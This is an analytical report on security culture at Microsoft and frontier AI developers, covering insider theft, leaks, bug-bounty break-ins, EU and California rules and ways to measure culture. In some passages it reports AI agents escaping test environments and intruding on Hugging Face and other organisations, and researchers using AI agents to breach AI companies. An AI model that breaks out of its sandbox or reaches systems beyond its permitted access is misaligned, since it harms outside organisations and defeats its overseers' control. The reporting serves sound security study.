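Microsoft says the programme is working. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reported in September that company leaders were seeing results after years of embarrassing hacks. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, and if it still has 28, the other ten fall into none of these groups.

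The most impressive figures concern technical controls. Microsoft claims in *Securing our future* (2026) that phishing-resistant login methods protect 99.97% of its user-device combinations, and that it has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. Even at that rate, 300 in every million combinations would lack this protection, and the Russian hackers got in through a single forgotten account.

There is less evidence about habits. More than 99% of Microsoft's full-time employees completed a compulsory course that includes security, but that is little evidence of what they do afterwards. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. This is encouraging, but employees may feel they should sound enthusiastic because their performance reviews now cover security. Better evidence would be how often security staff delayed a launch,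 or how quickly employees reported their own mistakes.

All these results come from Microsoft, and the government has not checked them as it checked the company in 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board carried out that review, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. According to a New York Times warning reported in Bug.hr's *Microsoft objavio vlastiti sigurnosni AI model za obranu*, Microsoft's claims for a security model it released in 2026 also rest on internal measurements, because the company did not let independent evaluators test the model before release.

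Attacks continued in July 2025, when hackers, some of them linked to China, exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. The victims included the NNSA, the agency responsible for Y-12, which said the attack had reached very few of its systems. Microsoft acknowledged that its first fix had not fully worked. Much of SharePoint's code is older than the Secure Future Initiative, so the flaws are weak evidence about Microsoft's current culture, though the incomplete fix is somewhat better evidence.

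In the same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers and typed in their commands, but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the arrangement followed government rules, and ended it for those systems within days. A two-person rule can fail even when both people do what the company asks, if the one checking can't judge the other's work.

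Critics also question Microsoft's incentives. SecurityWeek objected that the company was using its own security problems to sell customers more expensive products. The State Department had needed logs from one of those products to notice the 2023 intrusion, and the Board told cloud companies to stop charging for such logs. Microsoft has since made more of them free. In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims", after hackers had exploited an outdated encryption method in Windows to attack a hospital company. Microsoft replied that it discouraged customers from using the method, but that switching it off at once would break many of their systems.

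The Microsoft case shows that a large software company can quickly change its reporting lines, bonuses and login methods when its leaders insist. It doesn't show how long habits take to change. Gates's 2002 message apparently lost its influence over the years, and leaders change jobs. Charlie Bell, who ran security when the company linked performance reviews to security work, no longer holds that post. Hayete Gallot, who returned to Microsoft in February 2026, now runs its security business.

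AI developers that are much smaller than Microsoft could probably change faster, and they have less old software to repair. But Microsoft moved decisively only after a government panel had publicly criticised it and attackers had stolen email from some of its most important customers. An AI developer that gets ahead of its competitors by neglecting security may not face that pressure until someone has stolen its model weights.

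### Obstacles to adopting the practices

| Practice | Behaviour it aims to change | Main obstacle at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting to an independent body | Staff keep near misses to themselves | There are so few developers that readers can guess which one a report describes |
| Just culture | People hide their own mistakes | A spy's cover story can look like an honest mistake |
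| Unannounced attacks on live systems | Defenders ignore odd signs, and managers postpone repairs | Testers may learn secrets or disrupt training |
| Sharing threat information | Companies keep quiet about attacks on them | Competition, and unclear antitrust and export rules |
| Insider-threat programme | Nobody connects the warning signs that different colleagues have noticed | Researchers who dislike monitoring can easily find another job |
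| Duty to report suspicious contacts | Staff dismiss a strange approach as ordinary networking | Open discussion with strangers is a normal part of research |
| Security in performance reviews and bonuses | Managers put launches ahead of security | Training attendance is easier to measure than good judgement |
| Deputy security chiefs in product divisions | Product teams consult security staff too late | A deputy who cannot delay a launch has little influence |

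## What happened at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The public record of security failures at frontier AI developers is short and uneven. It includes one conviction, one pending criminal charge, several intrusions that the companies have at least partly confirmed, and many complaints that employees made anonymously to reporters. It probably leaves a lot out. For instance, the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only when the New York Times reported it the following year.

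### The theft at Google

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* reported that he allegedly shared them with two Chinese companies, and that the thefts began soon after a Chinese AI start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. NDTV reported that he had taken thousands of pages. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

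Google said in 2024 that it had strict safeguards against theft. It said its own investigation had found that Ding took numerous documents, and that it had then quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague may have seen this as a small favour. The guilty verdict doesn't prove every detail of the indictment, but if this one is true, a habit of politely refusing such favours might have exposed Ding's absence.

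### What staff said in 2024

In the same month, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned on the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It wrote that many technical staff at frontier developers privately considered their employers' security inadequate against a sophisticated attacker's sustained attempts to steal intellectual property. One employee described a lax approach to safety at their company and attributed it to a wish not to slow down the work.

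The report doesn't identify these employees or match their complaints to companies, so no company could respond to individual complaints. The authors also wanted strict government controls on AI and may have given more space to accounts that supported such controls. But the employees' judgement of security is easy to believe because it agrees with Ladish's and Thiergart's estimates.

Security may have been worse at smaller companies. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who had advised some of them, told Axios that they "just haven't thought about it at all", especially when investors wanted a quick launch. As a simple first step, he recommended listing the company's secret data and who can access it.

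### Anthropic's leaks in spring 2026

In late March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public. Five days later a routine software update accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic blamed human error for the leaks and said the update had exposed no sensitive customer data. The commentary *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) attributes them to a gap between AI companies' rapid growth and their weak operations.

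In April Anthropic announced it would release Claude Mythos, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, only to a limited group of testers. Members of a private online forum got access the same day and kept using the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor.

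If the report is accurate, the group could use Mythos but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards, and it acted slowly or not at all on their questions about weaknesses in the software it used to manage day-to-day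 safety.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI was strengthening security in research and testing, but acknowledged "a need to move faster". His published reply did not address the emails directly.

This is better evidence than most anonymous complaints, because the reporters saw the messages. But it is still unclear whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack, since a company could ignore a good warning and then be attacked through a different weakness.

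In November Reuters published a longer history of complaints at OpenAI, which NDTV carried. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had raised concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some employees came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. The complaints concerned the shared code repository and the research documents that OpenAI kept on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

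Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the "sandboxes" where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states.

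The two articles support each other, but perhaps less than they seem to, since the same unhappy employees may have been sources for both. Complaints also tend to come from people whose advice the company did not take, because an employee whose warning led to a quick repair has little reason to call a reporter.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. On 23 July it began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity evaluations and found cases, some dating back to April, in which its models might have accessed the internet. Anthropic said it stopped all such evaluations that day and that it had run them on equipment with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says that misconfigured test environments had given the models unauthorised access to the systems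 of three organisations. Anthropic then temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security and reorganised. No published account describes earlier warnings from Anthropic's staff, though reporters have looked less closely at its internal debates.

### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

Also in July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached an internal code repository. The operation took "less than 72 hours", the researchers said in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

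The researchers proposed a code change to prove they had access, then stopped and reported what they had found. OpenAI fixed the problem on its side in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. The payment covered only the flaw in OpenAI's own systems, because the company's reward programme excluded the outside forum software the researchers had also exploited.

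The repair was quick, but OpenAI was less gracious towards the researchers at first. In a Slack channel OpenAI shared with Hacktron, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. One of the researchers told Frenkel and colleagues, "We just felt like they were angry at us". Stuckey later apologised, and Pusateri thanked the researchers.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, had trouble getting OpenAI to act on a flaw that would let an attacker read a user's entire private chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, said the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised,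 which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account unless Pusateri was counting from when the right people saw the reports.

Hacktron gains publicity from a successful break-in, but OpenAI has confirmed that the researchers shared their findings, and the reporters saw copies of Stuckey's message. The message matters because employees could see how a senior colleague treats people who bring bad news, though his apology gave them a better example.

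### The hidden recorder

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national then working as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with trying to record audio through a device hidden in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. NDTV reported that this person tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

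No court has ruled on these allegations. Mint reports that Alfozan's lawyer called them "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge is for illegal recording, not for stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

OpenAI says it found the recorder itself. Widmann cited the company's recent actions as evidence of its security programme "doing its job". OpenAI deserves more credit if the find came from a good control, such as routine searches of meeting rooms, or a good habit, such as employees reporting anything odd, than if it was luck.

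Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". There may be others, but a single arrest isn't enough to work out how many.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In early October a start-up called Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems, The Washington Post reported later that month. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

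Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic has confirmed that Cathedral accessed "a limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

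The two companies also disagree about how they each behaved. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

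Cathedral and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI-based cybersecurity, which a frightening report helps advertise, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The opinion closest to neutral comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who examined the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious and that Anthropic could have done much better, but also said that connecting outside software to internal systems is a problem for every large company.

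Infobae describes every AI developer as two companies. One guards its models closely, while the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack, using the same software as an ordinary business. This fits the reports from Hacktron and Cathedral, neither of which claimed to have reached any weights. But the distinction is less reassuring for algorithmic insights, which researchers discuss on Slack. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and one of the Hacktron researchers both criticised developers for running such consequential projects on Slack.

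### Applying the two-question test

The two-question test for breaches can't sort all of these events, because for many of them outsiders don't know the answer to at least one of the questions.

| Event | Did a suitable control exist and go unused? | Had anyone warned leaders? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at Google | Partly: a colleague allegedly defeated the badge check | No known warning | Too weak to judge the company, though the badge is evidence of one bad habit |
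| Anthropic's March leaks | Unclear | No known warning | Too weak, though two leaks in five days suggest poor checking |
| Access to Mythos | Unclear | No known warning | Too weak |
| OpenAI's test incident | Unclear | Yes, according to two employees and messages that reporters saw | Probably leaders' priorities, if the monitoring would have helped |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Yes, its usual monitoring | No known warning | Partly culture |
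| Hacktron: getting in | Unclear | No known warning of these flaws | Too weak |
| Hacktron: reaching the code | Partly: OpenAI restricted access to some repositories but not this one | Yes, according to five people | Probably leaders' priorities |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Unclear | Some staff had warned that internal information was too widely available | Too weak, and the charge is unproven |
| Cathedral's break-in | Unclear | The April report about a vendor may count | Too weak |

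In Anthropic's test incidents, the models ran without two protections that Anthropic uses in its released products: classifiers, which block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Anthropic had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they could have stopped the models from attempting the tasks it wanted to measure. Monitoring need not have interfered with the tests, and someone watching them might have noticed the problem in April instead of July.

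The April report about Mythos is a weak warning by comparison. Anthropic's leaders learned from it that outsiders might get in through a vendor, but the software that Cathedral exploited in October belonged to different parts of the business. A company has so many suppliers that its leaders cannot tell from a general warning about vendors which control is missing.

OpenAI's code repository is the most useful case because the employees' complaint was specific, lasted for years and concerned something OpenAI could change. The company might answer that it had considered the complaint and decided that easy access was worth the risk, especially as it kept the model weights elsewhere. That decision would be defensible if someone had recorded the reasons and reviewed them once AI agents could search a huge, confusing codebase that earlier attackers might have given up on.

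### Training, hiring and larger rewards

The companies have responded partly by teaching their staff about spies. In one scenario in OpenAI's training, a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and seduction. OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about espionage, according to Mint.

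Trials of phishing training give some reason to doubt that these lessons will change behaviour much, but no technical control could replace them in a place like a playground. OpenAI could measure whether the training works by tracking how many employees report strange approaches and how soon they do so. The advice to wipe whiteboards is worth giving even if it rarely matters, because wiping one takes ten seconds.

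Developers are also hiring former intelligence officers and similar specialists. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

Both companies more than doubled their hiring in less than a full year. The figures count new hires but not departures, and they depend on which jobs Revelio classes as counterintelligence. The companies were also growing fast, so the specialists' share of the workforce may have risen much less than their number.

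The Financial Times reported that some of Anthropic's recruits from the US intelligence community work on "internal risk", which includes watching the company's own staff (cited in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its personnel strictly and monitors insider risk. In a filing before its shares went on sale, it said that people using "false identities" had applied for jobs, and warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they were hired. OpenAI has separated public from private meeting rooms. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where the company's Superintelligence Lab works.

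Specialists can investigate a suspicious approach, but they need colleagues, including the most powerful people in the company, to tell them about it. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that executives should learn to recognise manipulation, and that others need a way to step in when the boss won't listen. By the time a security officer objects to an executive's new friend, he said, the executive may be too attached to accept the warning.

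OpenAI has also moved engineers to security work, though accounts differ on how many and for how long. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve security infrastructure. According to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, OpenAI had asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. For a company in a race, a reassignment would be a serious sacrifice, much larger than having developers set aside, say, an afternoon a week.

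In early November, after Reuters had asked about the employees' complaints, OpenAI announced another "security sprint". This time it brought in Cathedral, the company that had just broken into Anthropic, to help test its systems. That break-in makes Cathedral a sensible choice for finding weaknesses. But Cathedral now earns money or publicity from one developer while criticising another, which readers of its next report should keep in mind.

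At the same time, OpenAI raised its rewards for outside researchers. Critical flaws in its main products now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if they are exceptional. Bonuses for good reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI also applied the new rates to rewards from the previous 30 days, but this did not cover Hacktron's $6,500 or Objective-See's $500, which were earlier.

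Larger rewards should attract more skilled researchers, and some who might otherwise have sold a flaw to criminals. But Wardle's main difficulty was getting the right person to read his report. If higher rewards bring in many more reports and OpenAI doesn't add people to read them, the next urgent one could wait even longer.

### Does competition make leaders choose speed?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Joshua Saxe, who works for an AI security firm, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very quickly and focused on beating its competitors.

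One reason to expect this is that a company bears only part of the cost of a breach. Suppose extra security work would delay a launch and cost a company $100 million, but would cut the chance of a serious breach from 3% to 1%. The work pays for itself only if a breach would cost the company more than $5 billion. If a breach would cost the company $2 billion and other people $10 billion, the work is worth $240 million to everyone combined but only $40 million to the company. A close competitor makes the problem worse because customers may leave during the delay, which raises its cost.

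However, competition also gives companies a reason to protect their secrets, because their future profits depend partly on methods their competitors don't have. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a rival model. Competition should therefore weaken security most where a failure harms others rather than the company itself. The exchange about monitoring fits this prediction, because the victim of OpenAI's test was Hugging Face. The shared code repository fits it less well, since OpenAI left its own valuable information open to many employees.

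Other causes could explain that openness. Machine-learning research comes from universities, where people discuss their work freely, and NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts staff and helps produce ideas. A company that adds thousands of employees in a few years may also keep the habits of a small one without anyone deciding to. Security can also fail without competitive pressure, as it did at Y-12, which had no competitor but left a camera broken for half a year.

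Leaders do sometimes give up speed, so DePue's claim is too strong if it means they never do. OpenAI temporarily slowed its work in August, after the Hugging Face attack and signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it wanted time to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused the training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed, and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Anthropic also lost time when it halted its evaluations and some of its training. DePue had left OpenAI before any of this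 happened.

All these delays followed an incident or an internal warning that the companies could no longer easily ignore, and by then reporters and officials were watching. The earlier emails about monitoring are the best evidence of what OpenAI's executives did without that pressure, and they show the executives putting the release date first. One exchange can't establish how every developer behaves, but it supports the narrower claim that competition makes leaders slow to act on security until a failure shows the harm of neglecting it. Companies that want to act earlier would find it easier if their competitors had to do the same.

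## How security culture can be required, measured and audited

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the California law SB 53 now each cover several competing developers. Both deal mainly with technical controls and paperwork, but they also address how people behave to some extent.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity for those models and the equipment they run on. A company can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

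Each signatory defines which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and puts in place protections that meet this goal. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased model weights, such as encryption, background checks on people who could access the weights, and security tests by outsiders. If somebody steals the weights, the signatory has five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report.

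Signatories also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". Possible signs listed in the Code are that leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Others are that anonymous surveys find people comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on reports without retaliating. No other rule for AI developers comes as close to requiring a culture. But these signs are only examples, and a company could claim a healthy culture by showing two or three of them. They also concern "systemic risks", the Code's term for very large harms, so everyday security habits count only where they could contribute to such a harm.

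SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection. A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little.

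The law also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may give the authorities evidence of a serious danger, and large developers must provide them with an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. An engineer in another role who notices a poorly secured copy of the weights might not be protected by this law, although California's general whistleblower law could still cover her.

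SB 53's definition of an incident has a larger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model's weights and did nothing with them for a year, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU but probably not to California.

### What the companies promise

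METR compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025 and found that eleven covered the security of model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some frameworks commit companies to deleting a model's weights if they can't control the risk, while others commit them only to pausing development.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "mandatory periodic infosec training" for all employees, to teach secure practices and foster a security mindset. Anthropic also expected its ASL-3 standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related areas. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, contains neither the training commitment nor the staffing estimate.

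Anthropic may still be training its employees. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and its employees have received warnings about espionage. It also keeps a separate framework for SB 53. But an employee who thinks the training has become inadequate can no longer cite this policy.

Other commitments that affect behaviour have survived or become stronger. Employees can report violations of the policy anonymously to more than one person, including an executive outside the reporting line of the officer who runs the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect employees who report from retaliation and update its board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something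 might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

Anthropic now lists many of its security plans in a separate roadmap, as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace of development.

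When Anthropic published its SB 53 framework, it said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. This is true of commitments in a company's legal framework, because the company must publish any important change and explain it, but the law doesn't require companies to include their voluntary commitments in that framework.

| Source | Duty to have controls | Duty that reaches behaviour | Who can enforce it |
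|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Protections that stop the attackers a company has named | Promote a healthy risk culture, for example by acting on staff reports | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Follow a published plan to protect unreleased weights | Provide an anonymous channel and don't retaliate | California's attorney general and, over retaliation, the employee |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Investigate staff reports and don't retaliate | Anthropic's leaders and board |

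An inspector can check the duties in the first column by looking at a computer system. Those in the second are harder to check because they mostly concern what managers do when an employee brings bad news. None of the three sources requires a company to show that its employees report mistakes quickly or read requests before approving them.

### Grading the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers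 proposed the scores for each company, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On the criterion for risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower, although nearly all of them had written something about protecting weights.

The chip designer NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75%. Its framework describes making risk awareness part of engineers' and product managers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50%, xAI partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic earned its score for the periodic security training that its policy no longer includes, so that score is out of date.

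The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that a company with good habits and a short framework would score badly. A company could also write a good framework and ignore it, and the researchers point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had promised. NVIDIA's 75% therefore shows that a company can put specific promises about culture in writing, but not that its engineers are more careful than Google's. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI, where they did this work, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third overall.

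### Asking the staff

A company can start to find out about conduct by asking its employees. The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q), which Kathryn Parsons and colleagues in Australia published in 2014, contains 63 statements about passwords, email, internet use, social media, mobile devices, handling information and reporting incidents. Each of these seven subjects has three topics, and each topic has one statement about what employees know, one about their attitude and one about what they do. For example, employees rate how far they agree that reusing passwords is acceptable (knowledge), that it is safe (attitude) and that they avoid it (behavior).

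The differences between these answers can be more useful than the total, because they help show whether employees break a rule through ignorance or for a reason that more training won't fix.

The HAIS-Q measures individuals, though, and averaging their answers can hide the group that matters most. Suppose 1,000 employees answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and 30 of them can copy the model weights. If those 30 average 2.0 and everyone else averages 4.5, the company's score is 4.43. Reporting the 30 separately would reveal the problem, but people in such a small group may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

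Questionnaires are also the easiest measure to game. A manager whose bonus depends on the score can tell her team that head office wants good results, or send out the survey the day after a training session. Employees may give flattering answers without encouragement, because few will admit to sharing a password if their boss might find out. Asking how often people on the team share passwords, rather than whether the respondent does, makes it a little easier to answer honestly. It also comes closer to the NCSC's idea of culture as what people at work consider normal. Schein doubted that any survey could reveal a group's basic assumptions, because its members no longer notice them.

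### The IAEA's self-assessment

The IAEA recommends that nuclear operators combine surveys with interviews, document reviews and observation, so that each method can check the others. At an AI developer, for example, 90% of employees might say in a survey that they would report a lost login key, but the company might have only two such reports on record for the year. In interviews, several people might mention that a colleague who lost her key had to explain herself to a vice-president. An assessor walking around the office at lunchtime might also find keys left in unattended laptops. Together, these findings would suggest that employees are careless with their keys and that the vice-president's response has discouraged them from reporting losses.

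Combining methods makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. Because the operator is assessing itself, managers can choose cheerful people for the interviews and tidy up the documents beforehand. Documents can also be false, as the guards' attendance sheets at Y-12 were. Staff also behave better when they know someone is watching. Choosing interviewees at random, not announcing visits and borrowing assessors from another part of the company would help.

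As with nuclear peer reviews, people are more likely to answer a security culture assessment frankly if a regulator can't use their answers to decide on a fine.

### Records of behaviour

A company can record what people do instead of relying on their opinions. It could measure how long employees take to report a mistake, how many temporary exceptions to security rules have run past their deadline, or how often approvers refuse a request. Wishful thinking is less likely to distort these records, but a badly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour.

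Suppose employees at a company make 100 security mistakes in a year. They report 60 within an hour and 20 after a week, and never report the rest. The company calculates that it received 75% of the reports within an hour. Managers then scold everyone who reports late, and the following year the late reporters keep quiet. The company now receives 100% of reports within an hour, but the security team learns of 20 fewer mistakes.

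To avoid this, the company needs a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on people reporting them. Automated scanners can find some kinds, such as access keys that an engineer has accidentally published in code. If a scanner finds 50 exposed keys and employees had already reported 20 of them, the reporting rate for mistakes of this kind is about 40%. If employees reported 40 keys in total, the company can also estimate the total number of exposed keys, including those nobody found, as 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate assumes that the scanner and the employees find keys independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the true number is higher than the estimate.

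Someone could still game this measure by telling engineers when the scanner will run. Other measures have similar weaknesses. A target for refusing access requests, for example, would lead approvers to refuse a few harmless requests to meet it. It is safer to track several records at once and not base anyone's bonus on them.

### Do better scores go with better outcomes?

The strongest evidence comes from nuclear safety. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) draws on a survey of 2,876 people at 63 U.S. nuclear sites, about 97% of the total. It compares each site's scores with records of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspectors' findings, from around the time of the survey and from the following year. Sites with better scores tended to perform better at the time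 of the survey. The relationship with later performance was less consistent, and the results varied with the aspect of culture and the measure of performance.

With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of that size would account for only about 6% of the variation between sites, so a site's survey score could be informative and still be a poor guide to whether the site will have trouble next year.

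The study also can't show that good culture caused good performance. People may think better of management because their plant rarely breaks down, or a well-funded owner might provide both newer pumps and more considerate supervisors. Checking performance a year later helps with the first problem, because later events can't have influenced earlier answers, but not with the second.

*The Influence of Organizational Information Security Culture on Information Security Decision Making* (Parsons, Young and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 500 Australian employees. Employees who described a better security culture at their organisation also tended to make better security decisions, and the relationship was statistically significant. However, both measures came from the same people's answers, and someone who likes her employer or wants to appear conscientious may answer both sets of questions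 favourably. The survey also compared individuals rather than companies, so it doesn't show whether companies with a better culture suffer fewer breaches.

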